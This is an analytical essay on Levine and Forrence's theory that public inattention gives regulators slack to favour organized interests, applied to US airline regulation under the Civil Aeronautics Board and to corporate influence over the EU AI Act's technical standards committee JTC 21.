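# Levine and Forrence's theory of regulatory capture and the making of AI rules

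## How public inattention lets regulators favour organized interests

Regulatory capture is regulation that serves an organized interest, most often the regulated industry itself, at the expense of the general public. Scholars have debated it since at least the 1950s. Reiss (2014) traces the literature back to Marver Bernstein's 1955 study of the independent commissions that then regulated much of American business. Few scholars doubt that capture happens, but they need to explain why it doesn't always happen, and why an agency may expose an industry to competition after sheltering it for decades.

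In *Regulatory Capture, Public Interest and the Public Agenda*, Levine and Forrence (1990) argue that a regulator has room to favour the groups watching it when the public is not paying attention, but loses that room once the issue becomes one of the few that the public follows. According to *In Memoriam*, a 2017 tribute in the New York University Journal of Law & Liberty, Michael Levine held a string of university posts, played a key role at the federal airline regulator in 1978 and 1979, and worked as an executive at three airlines. His and Jennifer Forrence's argument grew out of the regulation of air fares but concerns rule-writing in general, so it also bears on the rules that governments now write for artificial intelligence.

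### Two accounts of why governments regulate

The older account, public interest theory, holds that government regulates because the public demands a cure for inefficient or unfair market practices. For example, a water company may face no rival because one company can serve a town more cheaply than two, and a factory's smoke harms people who never bought its goods. Posner set out this theory in *Theories of Economic Regulation* in 1974 before criticizing it. The theory does not explain how the wishes of millions of people, most of whom have never heard of the agency, reach the official who writes the rule.

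George Stigler, a Chicago economist, argued in 1971 that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry", because officials need votes and money and industries can deliver both. Carrigan and Coglianese write in *Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that firms much prefer rules that keep competitors out, because newcomers would arrive to share any subsidy. Such a rule might require a regulator to approve each new trucking route, or exempt existing firms from a costly new standard that entrants must meet.

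Stigler's industry wins too completely, and in 1976 Sam Peltzman put the losers back into the calculation. Suppose an official sets a price p. Political support, M, falls as the price rises, because consumers vote, and grows with the industry's profit π, because the industry rewards its friends. The official raises the price until the support gained from the industry by one more small increase equals the support lost among consumers:

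M<sub>π</sub> · π′(p) = −M<sub>p</sub>

Here M<sub>π</sub> is the support that an extra dollar of profit brings, π′(p) is the extra profit from a slightly higher price, and −M<sub>p</sub> is the consumer support lost because of that higher price. If consumers punish the official at all, the right-hand side is positive, so π′(p) must be positive too. Profit is then still rising at the price the official picks, so that price is below the one a monopolist would choose, and the industry gets only part of the profit it could make. But −M<sub>p</sub> depends on whether consumers notice the price and connect it with the official. If nobody notices, the term is zero and the industry gets its full monopoly price.

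Most explanations of why an industry notices regulation and its customers don't go back to Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A person who helps to pay for a lobbying campaign bears the whole of that contribution but shares the result with everyone in the same position, including those who gave nothing. Each therefore does best by leaving the work to others, and large groups with small individual stakes mostly stay unorganized. Olson allowed two exceptions. One member may have so much at stake that it pays for the campaign alone, or the group may be small enough for its members to bargain over how much each contributes. Producers often fit one of these descriptions and consumers seldom do. Croley (2000), in *Public Interest Regulation*, objects that striking and enforcing a bargain is itself work for the common benefit, so by Olson's reasoning a small group ought to fail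 as well. He also points out that people do join environmental and consumer groups, out of conviction or a sense of fairness. The imbalance is therefore real, but only a tendency. *What Makes Reform Happen?* (1983), published in *Regulation*, observed that regulation can also add to the imbalance, because a rule that protects some firms from competition gives them a reason to attend every later proceeding and defend it.

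By then, events had become hard to reconcile with the view of Stigler's side. The federal government had loosened regulation of airlines, trucking, brokerage commissions and cable television, and the airline industry had bitterly opposed the change. Levine (1981), in *Revisionism Revised?*, argued that the airline case supported bringing back public interest theory in a modified form. ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, credits Theodore Keeler with another compromise in 1984, in which regulators balance special-interest and public-interest pressure to get the most support. Peltzman himself proposed in 1989 that regulators moved towards deregulation when the industries' own benefits from regulation had shrunk. That explanation doesn't depend on public attention, and it remains the main rival to Levine and Forrence's.

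### From monitoring costs to slack

Their model starts from delegation. Legislatures write broad statutes and leave agencies to turn them into detailed binding rules, a process called rulemaking. Those details often determine who gains and who loses. To judge them and act on them, a citizen would have to find out that a decision is coming, understand it, and work out its effect on her own life. The time and money all this takes is the monitoring cost. It is high for technical subjects, and she has to spend most of it before she can know whether the matter was worth her trouble.

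An official who knows that almost nobody will make this effort has slack, which is room to depart from the general interest without anyone noticing and punishing the departure. Levine and Forrence use "the general interest" to mean the policy that the public would approve if it were informed and could act without effort or expense. Slack depends on the official's situation rather than character, so a scrupulous regulator in an obscure office has as much of it as a corrupt one.

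Organized groups keep watching regulators when the public does not. A firm may spend more on monitoring than a citizen would, since it hires lawyers and engineers, but the expense is small compared with its stake in the outcome. Engstrom (2013), who draws on Levine's entry on capture in a 1998 dictionary of law and economics, puts this asymmetry of stakes at the centre of the classic account. As a result, the people who call an official, send data and complain to the legislature may all come from one side. Legislators might correct for this, but they too rely partly on interested groups to tell them when an agency has gone astray, so they hear mostly from groups that can afford to monitor it.

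An official can use slack in different ways. He may serve the industry, in return for political support or in hope of a job. He may serve himself more directly, with a bigger budget or a quieter life. Or he may follow his own idea of the good, as a safety official might if he sets a stricter standard than people would vote for because he thinks they underrate the danger. Seidenfeld's *A Civic Republican Justification for the Bureaucratic State* treats these as separate dangers, with good reason, since an official's motive does not determine who benefits from the policy. A "self-regarding" official, the term used in *Why Weren't the Airlines Reregulated?* (Levine 2006), will serve the general interest when doing so is popular, and a sincere official may give an industry everything it wants because he has heard only its experts.

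The hope of a later industry job is probably a weaker motive for regulators to favour firms than is often assumed. Croley asks why a firm would reward a former official for a favour it has already received, when nobody could enforce the bargain. The firm might do better to hire the regulator who fought it hardest. He cites Paul Quirk's 1981 study of senior administrators, which found that neither career prospects nor budget worries consistently led them to favour the industry.

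Officials lose their slack when an issue reaches the public agenda, the few issues the public follows closely enough to reward or punish them for. A journalist, scholar or political rival can put an issue there by doing the monitoring once and passing the result to millions of people in a form they can easily absorb. Each has a private reason to do it (readers, reputation, votes), so the mechanism does not depend on public spirit. But the agenda is short, and new issues push out old ones. When attention moves on, the official regains much of the slack, while the firms' lawyers have stayed involved throughout.

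### A worked example

The following figures are invented. A proposed rule would raise prices slightly for 100 million people and raise the profits of five firms.

| | Citizens | Firms |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 100 million | 5 |
| Effect on each | loses $2 | gains $30 million |
| Total effect | −$200 million | +$150 million |
| Cost of learning about the rule, for each | $20 | $1 million |

The rule causes a net loss of $50 million. No citizen has a reason to look into it, though, because doing so would cost her $20 and save her at most $2. Each of the five firms spends $1 million to protect $30 million. Any one of them would willingly pay for the whole effort, so the group is an example of Olson's first way out. The regulator therefore hears from five firms and no citizens. He could favour the firms even more, since the rule could cost each citizen up to $20, or $2 billion in total, before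 it would be worth her while to look into it.

If a newspaper reports on the rule, the cost of learning about it falls to five cents, a fortieth of what the citizen stands to lose, and the ceiling drops from $2 billion to $5 million.

Knowing about a rule does not stop it, so the public is less powerful than this suggests. Suppose that writing to the agency takes a dollar's worth of a citizen's time and raises the chance of defeating the rule by one in a million. The letter is then worth $2 divided by a million to her, or two ten-thousandths of a cent. By the same calculation, even the five cents were wasted. So press coverage must work in some way other than convincing millions of people that a fight is worth their time. Most likely, people read the news and vote anyway, and a rival candidate can use what they have read. If one in a hundred of those affected switches her vote, a million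 votes move. The firms still have $150 million at stake, and good reason to spend part of it on publicizing their own version of the story.

In the reverse of this example, a rule would save 100 million people $2 each and cost five firms $30 million each. An inattentive public would never get that rule. Journalists would also find its absence harder to expose, because a rule that no agency has proposed makes a poor news story.

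### The unobservable public and the role of procedure

Nobody can observe what an informed public would approve. The example uses dollar totals as a proxy, but real people might knowingly accept a $50 million loss to keep five factories open in a poor region. Anyone who dislikes a policy can claim that an informed public would reject it. The policy scholar Philip Wallach makes this complaint about capture theories in general. In a review quoted in Democracy's *Getting Regulation Right* (2015), he says they allow "accusations of bad faith to be dressed up as value-neutral scientific evaluations" and let the accuser avoid showing how a policy fails the public.

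Croley avoids part of the difficulty by using a less demanding standard. He counts a rule as public-interested if it aims to serve broad, scattered interests and gives no unearned gains to a narrow group, and he leaves open whether the rule is wise. An observer can at least begin to check whether a rule meets that standard. Another test suits Levine and Forrence better. If they are right about the effect of public attention, an agency under the same statute should decide differently once coverage rises, and should move away from the organized group's position. This test doesn't require working out what a hypothetical public would want. But it can't establish that the change serves the general interest, because an attentive public may still be badly informed, and a scare can push a regulator away from the general interest just as a lobby can.

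Croley's own objection is about administrative procedure. Interest-group theory holds only if legislators control agencies tightly enough to deliver what their supporters expect in return for their support. The political scientist Mathew McCubbins and his co-authors had argued that administrative procedure gives legislators this control, because an agency that must publish a draft rule and invite comments cannot surprise Congress or the groups Congress protects. Croley replies that the same notice also reaches reporters, watchdog groups and public-interest lawyers, and that the comments let an agency build a factual record it can use to defend itself before Congress and in court.

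He supports this with three American cases from the 1990s. The Environmental Protection Agency tightened its limits on ozone and fine particles. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a rule on tobacco. The Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, allowed them to enter lines of business that insurers wanted to keep. Each agency went ahead despite strong opposition in Congress. The environmental agency invited more debate than the law required, through an early notice, regional meetings and satellite broadcasts. One mail campaign sent the FDA 300,000 letters against the tobacco rule, with no measurable effect. Representative John Dingell told manufacturers that he was "fully prepared to go to war" over the air rules, but took no action to stop them.

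Croley's three cases count against Stigler's theory more than against Levine and Forrence's. Smog and cigarettes were major news, and much of Croley's evidence comes from the newspapers of the time, so these two cases cannot separate the effect of procedure from the effect of public attention. The banking case drew less attention, but the banks wanted what the Comptroller gave them and the insurers opposed it. With an organized group on each side, this looks a lot like Peltzman's competition for support, although Croley argues that bank customers gained and that Congress had given the Comptroller no cue to help the banks. None of the three cases shows procedure alone defeating a united industry when the public wasn't paying attention.

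The objection is still partly right. Open procedure makes it easier for groups that regularly watch an agency, such as health charities, to monitor it, and they can reduce its slack even without press coverage. Courts also matter, and they sometimes rule against the agency, as in 2000, when the Supreme Court struck down the FDA's tobacco rule because Congress had never given the agency the power to regulate tobacco.

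### A stricter definition of capture

Under the model, any case that combines slack with a lopsided result can be read as capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that scholars have found capture far too easily. One of their examples is an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became attorney general, advising a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created the railroads' regulator. Olney wrote that the older such a commission grew, the more it would come round to the railroads' view. Writers have cited the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it shows only that one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected it. Carpenter and Moss make a similar complaint about a 1992 argument by the economist Kip Viscusi, who noticed that large textile firms had stopped asking for changes to a cotton-dust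 standard once they complied with it, and inferred that they now valued it as a barrier to new competitors. He may be right, but inertia or broad public support for the standard could also explain why the firms stopped asking.

Their remedy is to include a cause in the definition of capture. Wallach's review in The New Rambler, *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, gives the definition in full. Regulation must move consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, and it must do so "by the intent and action of the industry itself".

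If the five firms in the invented example never contacted the regulator, who drafted the rule carelessly and heard no complaint, the public would still lose $200 million and the firms would still gain $150 million. On the broad definition this is capture, because the rule serves an organized interest at the public's expense. Carpenter and Moss would not call it capture. They would also exclude a single bad decision, an agency that pads its own budget, and influence by a group outside the regulated industry, although Reiss is willing to count the last. The choice of definition affects the remedy, because limits on lobbying do nothing about a regulator whom nobody lobbied, whereas a paid consumer advocate might help. It also affects what evidence is needed. The intent and action that Carpenter and Moss require leave traces such as letters, meetings and draft clauses that reappear in the final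 text. An investigator who finds none of these has shown only that the firms had an opportunity to influence the rule and benefited from it.

In the same book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter treat capture as a matter of degree. A common distinction is between strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new scheme, and weak capture, where an industry has reduced the benefits of a regulation that is still worth having. If the five firms had lobbied year after year for rules like the invented one, that would be strong capture. If industry pressure had made a pollution limit half as strict, but the limit still saved more than it cost, that would be weak capture, and abolishing the agency would make the public worse off.

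## Airline regulation in the United States, 1938 to 1978

For forty years a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), decided which airlines could fly between American states, which routes they could serve and what they could charge. Many economists came to think that travellers would be better off without the Board, which would make it a case of strong capture. In 1978 Congress voted to close it, although most of the industry wanted to keep it. Levine, who had once worked at the Board as a lawyer, based his 1981 defence of public interest theory on its closure.

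### What the Board controlled

The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 required an airline to get a certificate to fly between any two places and approval for every fare. To win a new route, it had to prove that it was fit to run the service and that "public convenience and necessity" required it. John Barnum, a senior official at the Department of Transportation in the 1970s, writes in FindLaw's *What Prompted Airline Deregulation 20 Years Ago?* that the second requirement worked against newcomers. A newcomer would almost always take passengers from the airline already on the route, and the Civil Aeronautics Board treated that loss as a reason to keep the newcomer out.

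Levine changed his mind about why Congress agreed to regulate the airlines. In *Does Airline Regulation Benefit the Consumer?*, a 1976 article for a Caltech magazine, he described a plain case of capture, in which the airlines lobbied for a couple of years and a lawyer for their trade association drafted the law. By 1981 he thought that Congress had made an honest mistake. Airlines were failing in the Depression while new ones kept starting up, and legislators saw this as waste rather than as confidence in a young technology. Senator McCarran, who managed the bill, told the Senate that it would not freeze any airline's position. In 2006 Levine wrote that the law's origins were, after all, consistent with the economic theory of regulation. The facts in these accounts are compatible, since an industry can draft a bill that legislators sincerely believe in, but Congress's intentions are harder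 to establish than the Board's later actions.

### Forty years without a new trunk airline

In 1938 the country had sixteen trunk airlines, the carriers that flew the main long-distance routes. By 1978 ten remained, with 90 percent of the market, and the Civil Aeronautics Board had admitted no new ones. Levine noted that the industry had grown more than a hundredfold over roughly the same period.

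In the mid-1960s World Airways, a charter company, applied to fly scheduled services across the continent for $79. Levine, then at the Board, and an economist calculated that World would earn 30 to 40 percent on its investment with at most three-quarters of its seats full. The Board never ruled on the merits. According to Levine, it put the application at the bottom of its list and then dismissed it under a rule against applications that had gone unheard for three years. Barnum remembers the Board studying the application for six and a half years and then dismissing it because the record was "stale". World later applied again, proposing a fare of $89 when the regular fare was $174.

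Established airlines also struggled to expand. Continental waited eight years for permission to fly between San Diego and Denver, which the Civil Aeronautics Board granted only because a federal court ordered it to. From 1970 the Board also let airlines on the same route agree to limit the seats they offered, which antitrust law would otherwise have forbidden. By 1975 these agreements covered 29 percent of the three largest carriers' traffic.

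The Board did not control airlines that flew only within one state, and California, Texas and later Florida had cities far enough apart to support such airlines. The first two comparisons below come from Levine. Senator Edward Kennedy gave the third in *Competition in the Airlines* (1977), a debate on reform with Casey and colleagues.

| Route | CAB fare | Fare on an intrastate airline |
|---|---|---|
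| Los Angeles–San Francisco | $44 | $22.50 |
| Dallas–San Antonio | $37 | $25, or $15 on nights and weekends |
| Miami–Orlando | $36 | $18 |

Albert Casey, the president of American Airlines, objected that the intrastate airlines served no food, but he put the cost of food at $4, about 2 percent of the fare. The number of passengers sharing the cost of a flight mattered much more. According to Kennedy, Pacific Southwest Airlines fitted 158 seats into a Boeing 727 and filled 60 percent of them, or about 95, while American fitted 121 seats into the same model and filled 55 percent, or about 67.

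The comparison has limits, partly because California was not a free market. The state regulated fares within its borders throughout, and *An Evaluation of Intrastate Airline Regulation in California* records that it also controlled entry and routes from September 1965. Edwin Colodny, the head of Allegheny Airlines, doubted that steep fare cuts would work elsewhere, noting that only 32 markets in the country had more than 1,000 passengers a day. Lamar Muse of Southwest Airlines answered that traffic to the Rio Grande Valley had risen from 123,000 passengers in 1974 to 500,000 in 1976, after Southwest introduced low fares there. The evidence is strong for busy routes but weaker for those with few passengers. For the country as a whole, Jordan (1975), in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, concluded that regulation had let airlines charge as much as 50 to 100 percent more than they otherwise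 could. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, estimated in 1977 that travellers could have saved over a billion dollars a year.

### What capture theory could not explain

If Stigler's theory was right, a system this profitable to defend should have survived. Levine listed several features of the system's end that he thought neither Stigler's theory nor related theories could explain.

The airlines failed to stop deregulation even though they were well organized and well financed. Levine overstated their opposition when he called it unanimous. United said in September 1976 that it did not fear deregulation, and by June 1977 Continental and Airwest had joined it, according to FEE, a free-market foundation. A split industry is easier to defeat, and an official of the kind Peltzman described could have sided with the defectors. But the defectors were few and came late, and American, Eastern,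 TWA, Delta and most of organized labour continued to oppose deregulation.

The people who gained from deregulation were not organized, and many of them seldom flew. Frequent business travellers may even have lost, because high fares had been paying for frequent departures and empty adjoining seats. In 1976 Levine had called businessmen "a rather odd object for public bounty".

Most strangely, the Board itself asked Congress to take away its powers, although theories of bureaucracy predict that agencies will guard them. Alfred Kahn, the economist who chaired the Board under President Carter, had a professorship to go back to, but Levine answers that Kahn's predecessor, John Robson, and his successor, Marvin Cohen, were practising lawyers without tenure, and that career staff who were sceptical at first came to support reform too. Capture theory is also meant to hold whoever runs the agency,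 since an industry with that much influence should be able to keep reformers from the top job. In *The Theory and Application of Regulation* (Kahn 1986), Kahn gives a more practical motive, saying that he meant to move gradually but found that partial deregulation created more problems than it solved.

The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 scheduled control of entry and fares to end by 1983 and the Civil Aeronautics Board to close by 1985. Airlines had claimed that profits on busy routes paid for service to small communities. Congress kept some help for these communities but changed its form, and the Act required the Board to identify each subsidized service and its cost to taxpayers.

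### How the Board lost its slack

Levine did not yet write about slack in 1981, but he raised the possibility that scholarship makes it easier for voters to learn about the effects of regulation. He presented this only as a way defenders of capture theory might try to save it. That idea is central to the 1990 theory, and it fits much of the history of airline regulation.

Scholars were the first to monitor the Board. The Hoover Institution traces the work from Lucile Keyes, who criticized the limits on entry in 1949, through Richard Caves's 1962 book to Levine's 1965 article on fares in California. For years none of this restrained the Board, which stopped awarding new routes after 1969. The work appeared in law reviews and academic books, so monitoring the Board remained about as hard for ordinary travellers as before.

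That changed with Kennedy's Senate hearings, which ran from 6 February to 21 March 1975. The Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation* says he called them in response to new Board guidelines that would have ended cheap transatlantic charter flights. Kennedy (1976) reported in *The American Airlines Industry and the Necessity of Deregulation* that his subcommittee heard 72 witnesses over ten days and sent questionnaires to every airline and to the Board. The Senate usually handled aviation in a different subcommittee, led by Howard Cannon of Nevada, who was sceptical about deregulation. Levine noted that United still flew to the small Nevada towns of Elko and Ely because it valued Cannon's goodwill. Kennedy's hearings were also partly staged, since Barnum, the first witness from the executive branch to back deregulation, recalls writing both the questions and his answers the night before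 with Kennedy's counsel, Stephen Breyer, who later joined the Supreme Court. Levine and Forrence's 1990 theory does not require politicians to have purer motives than these.

The hearings made some old defences of regulation harder to use. Kennedy said the subcommittee got no credible answer when it asked airlines which routes subsidized which. The analysts who examined several airlines' books found no significant cross-subsidy. No traveller could have afforded to check the airlines' claims of cross-subsidy. After the hearings, the Board set up a review committee, which recommended deregulation. It had also become much harder for the Board to let an application like World's expire without a hearing, because senators were asking about the Board's delays.

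It is less clear when the issue reached the public agenda, or how high it rose. Barnum remembers growing public concern about fares and says that the success of the Texas and California airlines was well publicized. Colodny told the 1977 forum that most complaints concerned schedules and service, and cited a survey that ranked airlines first among all industries for value. Levine concedes that many members of the public opposed deregulation at first. As late as the spring of 1976, he predicted that it would not happen, because organized interests had too much at stake and consumers believed that regulation protected them. He expected the debate to make the Board only a little tougher on fares. The issue therefore most likely reached the public agenda between 1975 and 1978, but this estimate rests on participants' memories and arguments. Polls or monthly counts of news stories would be better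 evidence.

Public attention may also explain the vote in Congress better than it explains the Board's change of policy. Presidents Ford and Carter appointed chairmen who favoured competition, and those chairmen may have been following their own idea of the public good. The theory allows for that, but it would mean that the officials used their slack well, not that public attention took it away.

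### Had the profits already gone?

In *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation*, Peltzman (1989) offers the rival explanation that regulation had stopped making airlines more profitable. The Board fixed fares but did not limit the number of flights an airline could run on its existing routes. Suppose a flight costs $20,000. It needs 200 passengers to break even at a fare of $100, but only 100 at a fare of $200. If the Board sets the higher fare, airlines add flights to compete for passengers until the average plane carries about 100. Travellers pay double, and the extra money goes on fuel, crews and empty seats instead of profit.

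The share of airline seats filled fell from 63 percent in the 1950s to 48 percent in the early 1970s, according to Peltzman's figures in Brookings Papers on Economic Activity's *Summary of the Papers* (1989). He estimated that regulation was worth about 10 percent of revenue to the companies and their employees until the late 1960s, and argued that by 1978 it was worth nothing to the companies. That would matter in his 1976 equation because, if a higher fare no longer raises profit, π′(p) is close to zero, and an official who raises fares loses consumers' support without gaining any from the industry.

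Levine and the economist Roger Noll, who discussed the paper, replied that the payoffs from airline regulation had been rising. Peltzman has the stronger argument on profits. Robson told the 1977 forum that the airlines had only once in 25 years earned the 12 percent return the Board allowed them, a figure he had read in American Airlines' in-flight magazine. Levine himself had written in 1976 that the airlines were not making much money.

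Protection could still be valuable to airlines with low profits, depending on how much worse they expected to do without it. Levine thought that many managers preferred "limping along" to a market in which they might not survive. Most airlines fought deregulation to the end, unlike the railroads, which by Peltzman's account came to support it once they no longer profited from regulation. Share prices could help show whether protection still had value. If airline shares fell whenever the bill advanced, investors still valued protection, and if they didn't move, Peltzman's case would be much stronger. The test should also include wages, since unions may have been collecting gains that no longer went to shareholders.

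Trucking offers a second test. Union members there earned a premium of more than 30 percent, and it was growing when Congress loosened regulation. Peltzman admitted that this did not fit his theory, but it doesn't show that public attention was responsible. Showing that would require comparing industries with similar declines in profits but very different amounts of coverage.

If extra flights were draining the profits, the Board could limit flights, and its agreements on seat numbers were beginning to do that. Barnum lists displeasure with those agreements among the causes of reform. So both accounts may be partly right, in that competition in service used up the profits and scrutiny stopped the Board from restoring them.

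### Why the reform lasted

Under Levine and Forrence's 1990 theory, the airlines should have had another chance once the public lost interest. They had reason to try, since Levine found in 2006 that twenty-five years of competition had hurt airlines, unions and suppliers. His finding is also some evidence against Peltzman, because it suggests that these groups still had something to lose in 1978.

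Levine's abstract for *Why Weren't the Airlines Reregulated?* attributes the outcome to the airlines' inability to organize, not to public attention, and does not mention slack. Regulation had made airlines alike, so they wanted the same things from government. Competition let them adopt different strategies, which helped some and damaged others, and they could no longer unite to undo "a popular legislative program". The word "popular" leaves some room for the public's influence, but the explanation rests mainly on Olson's problem of collective action, which this time worked against the industry.

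The Act probably helped deregulation last by closing the agency. Officials cannot use slack to restore powers they no longer have, and passing a new statute would have meant a public fight in Congress. Some discretion survived because the Department of Transportation took over the Board's remaining powers, including its authority over mergers. Barnum, who had campaigned for deregulation, thought the department then approved airline mergers too readily.

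## Technical standards under the European Union's AI Act

Private committees write the detailed rules under the European Union's AI Act and keep the drafts confidential. This makes the rules much harder to check than the Civil Aeronautics Board's work in the 1970s, which a traveller could check by comparing two fares. Levine and Forrence's reasoning implies that organized interests should succeed in shaping the AI rules to their advantage.

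The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit, policing and critical infrastructure. Providers of these systems must, among other things, manage risks, use suitable data and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. The Act states these duties broadly and leaves the detail to technical standards, as EU product law has done since 1985. For example, a law might require toys to be safe, and a standard would then limit how flammable their fabric can be.

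In 2023 the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, to write the standards for AI. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, does the drafting. The Commission reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a system that meets this harmonised standard complies with the law, which is known as a presumption of conformity. Providers may show compliance in other ways, but this is the easiest. Most providers of high-risk systems also check their own compliance, according to *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying.

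### How a committee decides what is "acceptable"

Article 9 of the Act requires providers to reduce the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights until the remaining risk is "acceptable", but sets no threshold. In a hypothetical example, a company's software for ranking job applicants wrongly rejects 4 percent of qualified applicants under fifty and 7 percent of those over fifty. A technical standard could define "acceptable" by requiring the company to measure this gap, choose its own limit and record its reasons. The company could then set the limit at five percentage points and pass without changing the software. If the standard instead capped the gap at one point, the company would have to fix the software or give up the presumption of conformity.

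Standards bodies usually prescribe a process rather than a result. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that this tends to make results harder to enforce. This matters more for AI than for toys, because the Act is the first EU law to use harmonised standards for fundamental rights as well as for health and safety. In *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna (2023) doubted that standards bodies had the expertise or legitimacy to interpret such rights. According to *Standardised bias*, a commentary on the Act, a committee can either interpret them on its own authority, which it arguably lacks, or seek a consensus that may not exist among groups with conflicting interests.

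JTC 21 also had to decide what counts as a risk. The Act concerns harm to people, while ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, treats risk as a threat to the organization using it. An expert who sat on both the international committee and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that the international definition would have let firms balance people's rights against profit. Under that definition, the company in the hiring example could have weighed the harm to rejected applicants against the cost of retraining its software.

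According to the same expert, large American technology firms pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as its standard for quality management, which Article 17 requires. A Microsoft employee who had edited ISO/IEC 42001 was also JTC 21's editor for quality management. Other members objected, and the committee agreed to go through the text line by line, keeping what fitted the Act. The dispute held up the work for more than a year. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission said it had found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17, partly because of its notion of risk.

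This is the best-documented attempt to steer the standards. It failed, but it shows how much can depend on a definition. People outside the committee might never have heard of the attempt if a member had not talked to a campaign group.

### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the committee's members. Corporate Europe Observatory found 143 people by searching LinkedIn for those who said they took part and adding others identified by colleagues' posts or conference profiles.

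| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Remainder | 29 | 20% |

The group says that business holds 55 percent of the seats, which is the sum of the first two rows. Kroet (2025) reported that figure in the Euronews article *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*. More than half of the corporate members worked for European companies. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees among the members.

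The count is incomplete, because the Commission told the group that more than 200 experts took part. If there were exactly 200 and all 143 were among them, the business share could be from 39 to 68 percent, depending on who the missing 57 were. People who list their committee work on LinkedIn may also differ from those who don't, since consultants, for instance, have a reason to advertise it.

In January 2025 the Commission acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that most of the experts still came from industry. But its reply to the Ombudsman a year later cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The reply gives no response rate, and the results are on a platform closed to the public. The questionnaire and Corporate Europe Observatory's own sample may not differ by much, because consultants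 may have called themselves independent. Counting them that way would make the sample 62 percent non-corporate. The dispute is therefore largely about whom the consultants work for, which they don't have to declare.

Influence over JTC 21's standards also depends on the national standards bodies, which cast the votes. Business holds more than half the places on the French, British and Dutch committees that prepare those votes. The British committee had 89 members, two of them from civil society. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, although a head of delegation must present the national committee's agreed position.

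### What it costs an outsider to follow the work

A consumer group that wanted a say in the hiring standard would usually have to join a national body, pay its fee and cover its own travel. One non-profit participant waited nine months for access to the documents. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation said that attending the meetings while collecting her members' feedback was a full-time job. More than a third of the standards in progress closely resembled international ones, so a group that wanted to influence them early would also need to follow the international committee. Camille Dornier, who did this work for the European consumer organisation BEUC, said that would require twice the resources.

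Ordinary citizens cannot follow the drafting, however much time or money they spend, because CEN and CENELEC keep working documents inside the participating bodies. Their code of conduct also restricts what members can reveal about who else took part. The best public guide is ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which had about 500 subscribers when the Commission wrote to the Ombudsman. It warns readers that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers them to their national standards body for details.

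A multinational can easily pay the costs of taking part in standard-setting, and often pays them several times over, because it can join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch. One expert described hearing people from seven countries make much the same point, then learning that they all had the same line manager. The EU covers part of the cost for other interests by funding four organisations that represent consumers, workers, environmental groups and small businesses. Their average annual grants range from €366,000 for ETUC to €1.65 million for Small Business Standards. The grants cover work on all kinds of standards, not just those for AI, and none of the four organisations has a vote.

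In Levine and Forrence's model, an official has slack when firms are watching and the public is not. Under the AI Act, the firms' employees help write the standards, so the model probably understates the firms' advantage. The Commission has slack as well, since few voters would notice if it approved a weak standard. Press coverage is the usual remedy, but secrecy blocks it because journalists can't see the drafts either. Kroet could report who took part, but the public still had no text to judge.

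### Is AI especially prone to capture?

Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (AI & Society, 2025) is mainly concerned with powerful incumbents exploiting safety rules for economic or political advantage, according to Longterm Wiki's summary. Metcalf points to rapid innovation, information asymmetry and concentrated resources. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) takes up the same three factors in arguing against technology-specific laws.

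Two of these factors, information asymmetry and concentrated resources, are easy to find in JTC 21. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant, explained that a draft often starts as an empty page with a call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it and shape the draft that everyone else works from. The closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company spends on compliance. The seven raised hands are an example of the influence that concentrated resources can buy. Rapid innovation is a less certain cause of capture, because it makes officials depend on firms for up-to-date knowledge but can also produce new firms whose interests differ from the incumbents'.

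Metcalf worries about incumbents exploiting safety rules, which they would want strict enough to burden their rivals, as Stigler's truckers did. Corporate Europe Observatory instead accuses technology firms of wanting weak standards. Both concerns could apply to the same standard. One close to ISO/IEC 42001 would be cheap for a multinational that already follows it but expensive for a small firm starting from nothing. If strict and lax rules both count as signs of capture, however, no standard could disprove the theory.

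Dickinson's remedy is to rely mostly on general law, such as liability for harm, and let courts develop it case by case. Courts would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable, but would do so in public and after someone had been harmed.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, surveyed corporate influence on AI policy more widely. They sorted 27 mechanisms of capture into five categories, tested these on 25 articles, and then applied them to 75 Reuters stories. They marked 249 instances across the 100 articles. The two most frequent categories were influence over public debate and knowledge, and "elusion of law". The latter covers violations and contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation.

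Birhane and colleagues say that they do not measure how much capture occurs. Their method is also better suited to studying publicized conflicts than private ones. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, the articles covered large global AI events, and such coverage would seldom include a change to a clause in a closed working group. The high count for public debate may therefore partly reflect what journalists can see. The scheme is also much broader than Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, since a company can break copyright law without influencing a regulator.

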